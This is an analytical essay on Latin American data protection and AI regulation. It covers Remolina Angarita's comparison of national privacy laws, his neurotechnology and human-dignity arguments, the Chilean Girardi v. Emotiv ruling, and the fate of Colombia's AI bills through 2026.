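Late in 2024 Remolina, Brian Nougrères and three specialists from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico published a draft of a binding inter-American convention, with a chapter on data transfer and international collection. They complained that many laws in Latin America have no effect outside national territory. Their treaty would create a bloc of 34 countries with 660 million people, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights could issue binding interpretations of the treaty. They also wanted data protection authorities to cooperate directly, which they said already happened in the cases involving OpenAI, among others.

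A regional treaty is more realistic than the global one that Remolina had ruled out for the near future. But it would not bind China, where TikTok is based, according to the SIC, so the members would still need a way to pressure companies outside the bloc.

His report for SEGIB on updating the RIPD's 2017 common standards takes a softer approach. He wrote it as a consultant to help carry out a charter of digital rights that the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries approved in March 2023. He states that the opinions are his alone and do not commit SEGIB or its members.

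He first compared nine international documents, from the UN guidelines of 1990 to a Global Privacy Assembly resolution of 2023. He checked whether each one expressly included certain principles, individual rights, preventive measures, ways to transfer data abroad and requirements for regulators. The RIPD standards included every item in the last four categories and 12 of the 13 principles, missing only the prevention of harm. The case for updating them therefore rests mainly on subjects outside the checklist, such as AI, neurotechnology and international data collection.

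Remolina then applied much the same checklist to the general data protection laws of the 22 countries as they stood on 31 December 2024. He left out laws for particular sectors, such as credit bureaus. Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela had no general law at all. His percentages, converted into numbers of countries, give this picture:

| Subject | Most common items | Least common items | Countries with every item |
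|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Transparency, purpose, security, confidentiality: 18 | Legitimacy, proportionality, quality, accountability: 15 | 11 |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, deletion: 18 | Compensation: 10 | 7 |
| Preventive measures | Self-regulation: 11 | Privacy by design and by default: 6 | 5 |
| Ways to transfer data | Data subject's authorisation: 14 | Certification: 6 | 4 |
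| Regulators | Powers to investigate and penalise: 15 | Freedom from outside influence: 5 | 3 |

The laws largely agree on basic principles and on people's rights to see, correct and delete their data. They differ most on what organisations must do in advance, how data may leave the country and how independent the regulator must be. Eleven countries accept contract clauses as a basis for transfers, and nine accept binding corporate rules, internal rules that apply to every company in a group. A hospital chain with clinics across the region may therefore need different legal arrangements in different countries to send patient files to the same laboratory.

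These numbers measure what the laws say, not how well they work. A country gets the same credit for a vague clause as for a detailed duty that its regulator regularly enforces. The comparison also has no category for territorial scope, so it does not show how many of the 22 laws apply to a foreign company that collects data directly. This omission is surprising for Remolina, and it makes it harder to judge whether his main cross-border proposal is needed.

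The proposal would add a chapter on international collection after the existing one on transfers. Its wording is almost identical to Principle 23 in the UN report, so it has the same gaps. Of all the report's proposals, this one would matter most to the woman in Bogotá, because it addresses companies with no local office.

The chapter would change little by itself, even if the RIPD adopted it. Remolina Angarita accepts that countries would have to amend their own laws, that the four without a general law would have to pass one, and that governments would have to spend much more on their regulators. He recommends better pay, training and equipment, partly because authorities lose specialists to private companies. Only six of the 22 countries have laws that require the regulator to have enough staff and resources. An authority that cannot keep up with domestic complaints is unlikely to pursue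 a foreign chatbot company.

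## Human dignity as a limit on technology, and Colombia's AI policy and bills

To decide which uses of technology regulators should forbid, Remolina starts from human dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that others must respect. He applied this idea to neurotechnology in an April 2026 article for the journal of Spain's data protection agency.

### Whether everything possible is desirable

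Neurotechnologies are methods, tools or devices that record or change brain activity. They yield neurodata, information from a person's nervous system. In *Neurotecnologías, neurodatos y el futuro de la humanidad*, Remolina Angarita asks what kind of society people want and whether everything technically possible is socially desirable. The article discusses AI only briefly. He quotes a forecast by the Neurorights Foundation that generative AI will make brain scans easier to decode, and asks whether it is ethical to use algorithms to implant biases in someone's brain.

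He accepts that these devices may help people with Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy or depression. He fears that some people will use the devices to program others like puppets, and that humanity will split into a first class with enhanced brains and a second class with natural ones. He writes about the split as something that will happen, but gives no evidence that any existing device can improve a healthy brain that much.

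Remolina repeats a passage from his 2015 book that rejects both "technophobia" and "technofascination". He welcomes innovation that respects human rights and dignity, and warns that people who accept every new product uncritically may lose their rights or have to pay for them. Few companies or regulators would disagree with that. He is more demanding when he objects to letting the creators of technology determine how far human rights extend. He wants legislators, judges, academics and the public to take part in that decision.

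Remolina says he is offering material for reflection rather than answers, but he does make one firm request, that the UN adopt a universal declaration on neurotechnology and human rights. His model is the 1997 declaration on the human genome, which bans practices contrary to human dignity and gives reproductive cloning as an example. The example matters because it gives laboratories a clear case of a banned practice, when they could otherwise argue for years about what dignity requires.

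### Chile's reform and the Emotiv headband

Chile amended its Constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their life and their physical and psychological integrity. The amendment requires a law to set the conditions for using technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Remolina calls the reform a global precedent because it gives technology a purpose and does not leave its use on human beings to scientists and inventors alone. The clause does not list any forbidden uses, leaving Congress to define them.

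The Chilean Supreme Court applied the clause on 9 August 2023 in *Girardi v. Emotiv*. Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sold a wireless headband called Insight that records the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, who had used one, complained that the company kept users' brain data for research even after they closed their accounts. He also listed risks such as hacking, re-identification and unauthorised reuse. Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented, that Insight was not a medical device and that the risks were hypothetical.

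The Court ruled in Girardi's favour, finding a violation of his rights to integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product, Insight. The ruling rested on the narrow ground that Emotiv had put Insight on sale without all the necessary authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. Remolina Angarita acknowledges that a missing customs requirement decided the case and that the Court did not examine neurotechnology in depth. He values the judgment mainly because it was the first of its kind.

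The Chilean ruling is therefore a weak precedent for dignity as a legal test, since the same challenge might have failed against a headband with all its paperwork in order. It better supports requiring official checks before a product goes on sale, because the Court expected an authority to assess the risks first and did not accept Girardi's consent as a substitute for the missing evaluation. Under Colombia's accountability rule, by contrast, a company must produce its evidence when the SIC asks, which may be long after it has started collecting data.

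### A healthy student who wants a better memory

Most of the concrete principles in the article come from Brian Nougrères, the UN rapporteur, and Remolina summarises them. Her report of January 2025 has eight:

- human dignity
- treatment of neural data as highly sensitive
- mental privacy and consent
- ethics and human rights by design and by default
- precaution
- demonstrated accountability and security
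- non-discrimination
- effective protection of people's rights over their neurodata

Her July 2025 report on the elements of a model law is stricter. It would ban artificial manipulation of the brain except to protect health, diagnose or treat illness, or conduct research aimed at relieving suffering or improving health. It would also limit neurotechnology to medical purposes, to avoid creating first- and second-class humans. Like her 2024 report, it cites Remolina's 2015 book, so it is not independent support for his position.

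Under the July 2025 proposal, a healthy medical student in Bogotá could not use a brain-stimulating headset to raise exam scores by 10%, because there is no illness to treat. Does dignity require this restriction even if the student understands the risks and nobody is applying pressure?

There is a reasonable case that it does. If the headset costs a year's rent, the children of rich families will take more of the places in specialist training. Students who don't want to alter their brains may feel they have to buy one too. After some years, patients and employers might regard doctors without a headset as inferior, which is the division that worries Remolina.

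But dignity is also an argument for the student. According to the same UN report, each person has exclusive control over their neural identity, and a ban takes this decision away from them. A milder remedy for the inequality might be for the university to lend headsets to everyone. Fair access to neurotechnology is among the aims of the new "neurorights" in the January report, and lending would come closer to that aim than a ban. Private tutors already give some students an advantage, and few people consider tutoring an offence against human dignity.

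Treatment is also hard to distinguish from enhancement. A 68-year-old surgeon whose memory has declined normally with age is not ill, but the proposal counts health promotion and prevention as medical purposes, so a manufacturer could sell the surgeon the student's headset as protection against further decline. The student might then buy the same model for the same stated reason.

The dignity criterion is much easier to apply when someone other than the user controls the device. Suppose a hospital makes its trainee doctors wear the headset on night shifts and receives a record of their attention. A trainee who needs the job can hardly refuse, and the hospital is treating a person's brain as equipment. A device that secretly changed its user's political opinions would be worse. The criterion is weak in the student's case, where the possible harm comes from competition between people who have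 made their own choices. A legislator would have to decide that case on evidence about safety, price and social pressure. Remolina asks who should have access to cognitive enhancement, if it is ethical at all, and leaves the question open.

### An ethics framework and a national policy

AI laws face a similar problem, because a bill that makes dignity its leading principle must still specify what it prohibits. Colombia began with less binding measures, such as its 2021 AI ethics framework. Remolina seems to have made no readily available statement on that framework, the 2025 national AI policy or the country's AI bills, so his opinion of them is unknown.

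The 2021 framework sets out ethical principles that organisations can adopt voluntarily. Jay Vanegas, Padilla Santamaria and Rodelo Molina (2024), in *Políticas públicas ante la revolución de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, count work on an ethical framework as progress but conclude that the state is responsible for promoting, regulating and supervising AI. The national council for economic and social policy (CONPES) approves documents such as the 2025 policy, CONPES 4144, which gives government bodies goals and tasks. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank could not enforce the framework or the policy against the bank.

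*Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política*, an opinion column published in Semana in August 2026, argues that the country has AI documents but no policy. This is a little unfair to CONPES 4144, which is formally a policy. The column's call for public scrutiny of decisions about technology instead of slogans about innovation is better founded, because neither document gives a regulator the power to demand proof from a company.

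### The government's bill of 2025

Members of Congress have tried to fill this gap many times. In March 2026, 28 bills that dealt with AI in some way were pending. The main one was Senate bill 043 of 2025, numbered 324 in the House, which the science ministry and the ministry of information and communication technologies filed on 28 July 2025. *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025), the science ministry's summary of the bill, describes an adaptive approach that promotes innovation and centres on managing risk.

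The bill sorted AI systems by risk and had separate provisions for critical and high-risk systems. Article 6 required an impact assessment for high-risk systems. If the Cali bank's loan model had been classed as high-risk, the bank would have needed this assessment on top of the privacy study that the SIC already asks for in Circular 002. The requirement could also have covered the program that miscalculates the load on a bridge, because an AI law can apply even when no personal data is involved.

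Article 7 created a national AI authority and gave the science ministry the leading role, an awkward arrangement because the same ministry would have both promoted and policed AI. Fines could reach 3,000 monthly minimum wages (about 4.27 billion pesos, or roughly a million US dollars, at the 2025 minimum wage), compared with 2,000 under Law 1581. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

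The government asked Congress on 8 September 2025 to treat the bill as urgent. The committee report, Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025), came out on 12 December and recommended that the bill proceed to its first debate. The rapporteurs rewrote definitions and reorganised the penalties. They also removed the requirement that the authority warn and guide an organisation before its conduct could count as an infringement. They kept the ceiling on fines and did not create an independent authority.

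The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a working group that Universidad de los Andes and Universidad Externado have run since 2023, criticised both omissions. In a submission to Congress dated 26 March 2026, the group reported broad agreement on an autonomous and specialised AI authority, a closed list of prohibited practices, and rules that account for data and content crossing borders. The last point resembles Remolina's argument about international collection, but he is not among the 48 contributors named in the submission's second annex.

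This agreement carries some weight, but not much. The proposals came mainly from an online session on 29 October 2025 that began with 135 people connected and ended with 35. Participants included officials, companies, unions and academics, so their interests differed. They discussed the original text because the committee report did not yet exist, and the coordinators later added a comparison with the report. Participants disagreed on other matters, such as whether the ceiling on fines would deter large companies and whether risk management should be compulsory from the start.

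### Did it have to be a statutory law?

The ministries filed bill 043 as an ordinary bill. The working group could not agree whether the parts about personal data needed a statutory law, the stricter kind that Colombia requires for the core of fundamental rights.

An earlier group of legislators had chosen the stricter route. Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública número 05 de 2024* (2024) records a hearing on statutory bill 154 of 2024, which would have regulated AI and amended part of Law 1581. Alirio Uribe, one of the bill's two sponsors in the House, justified the choice by pointing to the principles at stake, starting with human dignity, and to the use of AI in health, education, policing and the courts. He wanted to ban some practices outright, including behavioural manipulation, social scoring and predictive policing. Like Remolina, he distanced himself from people who fear the technology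 and those who expect it to save the world.

The argument for a statutory law is strongest for new rights, such as a right to human review of an automated loan decision. The Constitutional Court could strike down such rights if Congress passed them by the ordinary procedure. The argument is much weaker for training programmes, research funding or a council of experts. A duty to assess the impact of a high-risk system lies in between. It obliges companies to do something without necessarily giving anyone a new right, but it could deeply affect the right to data protection if it determined when companies may process personal data.

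Congress could regulate AI through two laws, an ordinary one for institutions and technical duties and a short statutory one for new rights. But the statutory bill would be harder to pass and, unlike an ordinary bill, could not carry over into the next legislative year. Companies might therefore get the research money and the advisory council years before rejected applicants got the right to a review.

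### The end of the bill and the new government's plans

Bill 043 seems to have died in June 2026. The Senate's Sixth Committee, which deals with communications and technology, left it off the agendas for 2 and 9 June, according to Gaceta del Congreso's *Actas de Comisión* (2026). The agendas did include a rival, bill 42, by a group of legislators. The committee could not debate anything on 2 June because only five senators had turned up by 11:06 a.m. Its president blamed the presidential election campaign.

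Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 16* (2026) lists the technology bills that survived into the legislative year that began on 20 July, and neither Bill 043 nor Bill 42 is among them. An ordinary bill carries over only if at least one chamber has approved it in a first debate, so the most likely explanation is that Bill 043 never received that approval, despite the request for urgency.

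Legislators had already filed replacements by 6 August:

| Bill | Chamber | Aim | Stage on 6 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 025 of 2026 | House | Ethical and responsible development of AI | Waiting for rapporteurs |
| 065 of 2026 | Senate | Comprehensive regulation, with human dignity and human oversight among its principles | Not yet sent to committee |
| 125 of 2026 | Senate | Job stability and the use of AI at work | Not yet sent to committee |
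| 138 of 2026 | Senate | Promotion and responsible use of AI | Not yet sent to committee |

Bill 025 has almost the same title as the old government bill, without the words "competitive and innovative". Bill 138 has the same title as bill 42 and shares at least two of its sponsors. A new commission of members from both chambers is meant to coordinate such efforts. Its leaders, Senator María Lucía Villalba and Representative Daniel Briceño, want regulation that is based on evidence, proportionate to risk and not simply copied from foreign models. The working group also wanted to avoid copying Europe, but it asked for a list of prohibited practices. The commission's published aims do not include such a list.

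President Abelardo De La Espriella, who took office in August 2026, has so far put more emphasis on using AI than on limiting it. His government's technology plan for 2026 to 2030 shifts the focus from internet connections to talent, AI and innovation, with cybersecurity as another priority, according to El País' *Gobierno presenta Plan TIC 2026-2030* (2026). On 18 September he met David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, and made him an unpaid adviser on AI. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reports that the president wants AI to become state policy and Colombia to be the first "AI-native" country in Latin America. Murcia's *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* (2026) lists a smaller and more efficient state among the aims. A week after the meeting, the technology ministry called for faster adoption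 of AI, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA* (2026).

El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) describes the most concrete proposal, a draft guide from the national procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, for bringing AI into state contracting. If a town hall used an AI tool to rank applicants for service contracts, the tool might overlook four years of an engineer's experience. The SIC could not fine the town hall, so the engineer would have to hope that the Procuraduría took up the case. The final guide could reduce this problem by telling public bodies to test a tool before use, record each ranking, and have an official check the result before rejecting anyone.
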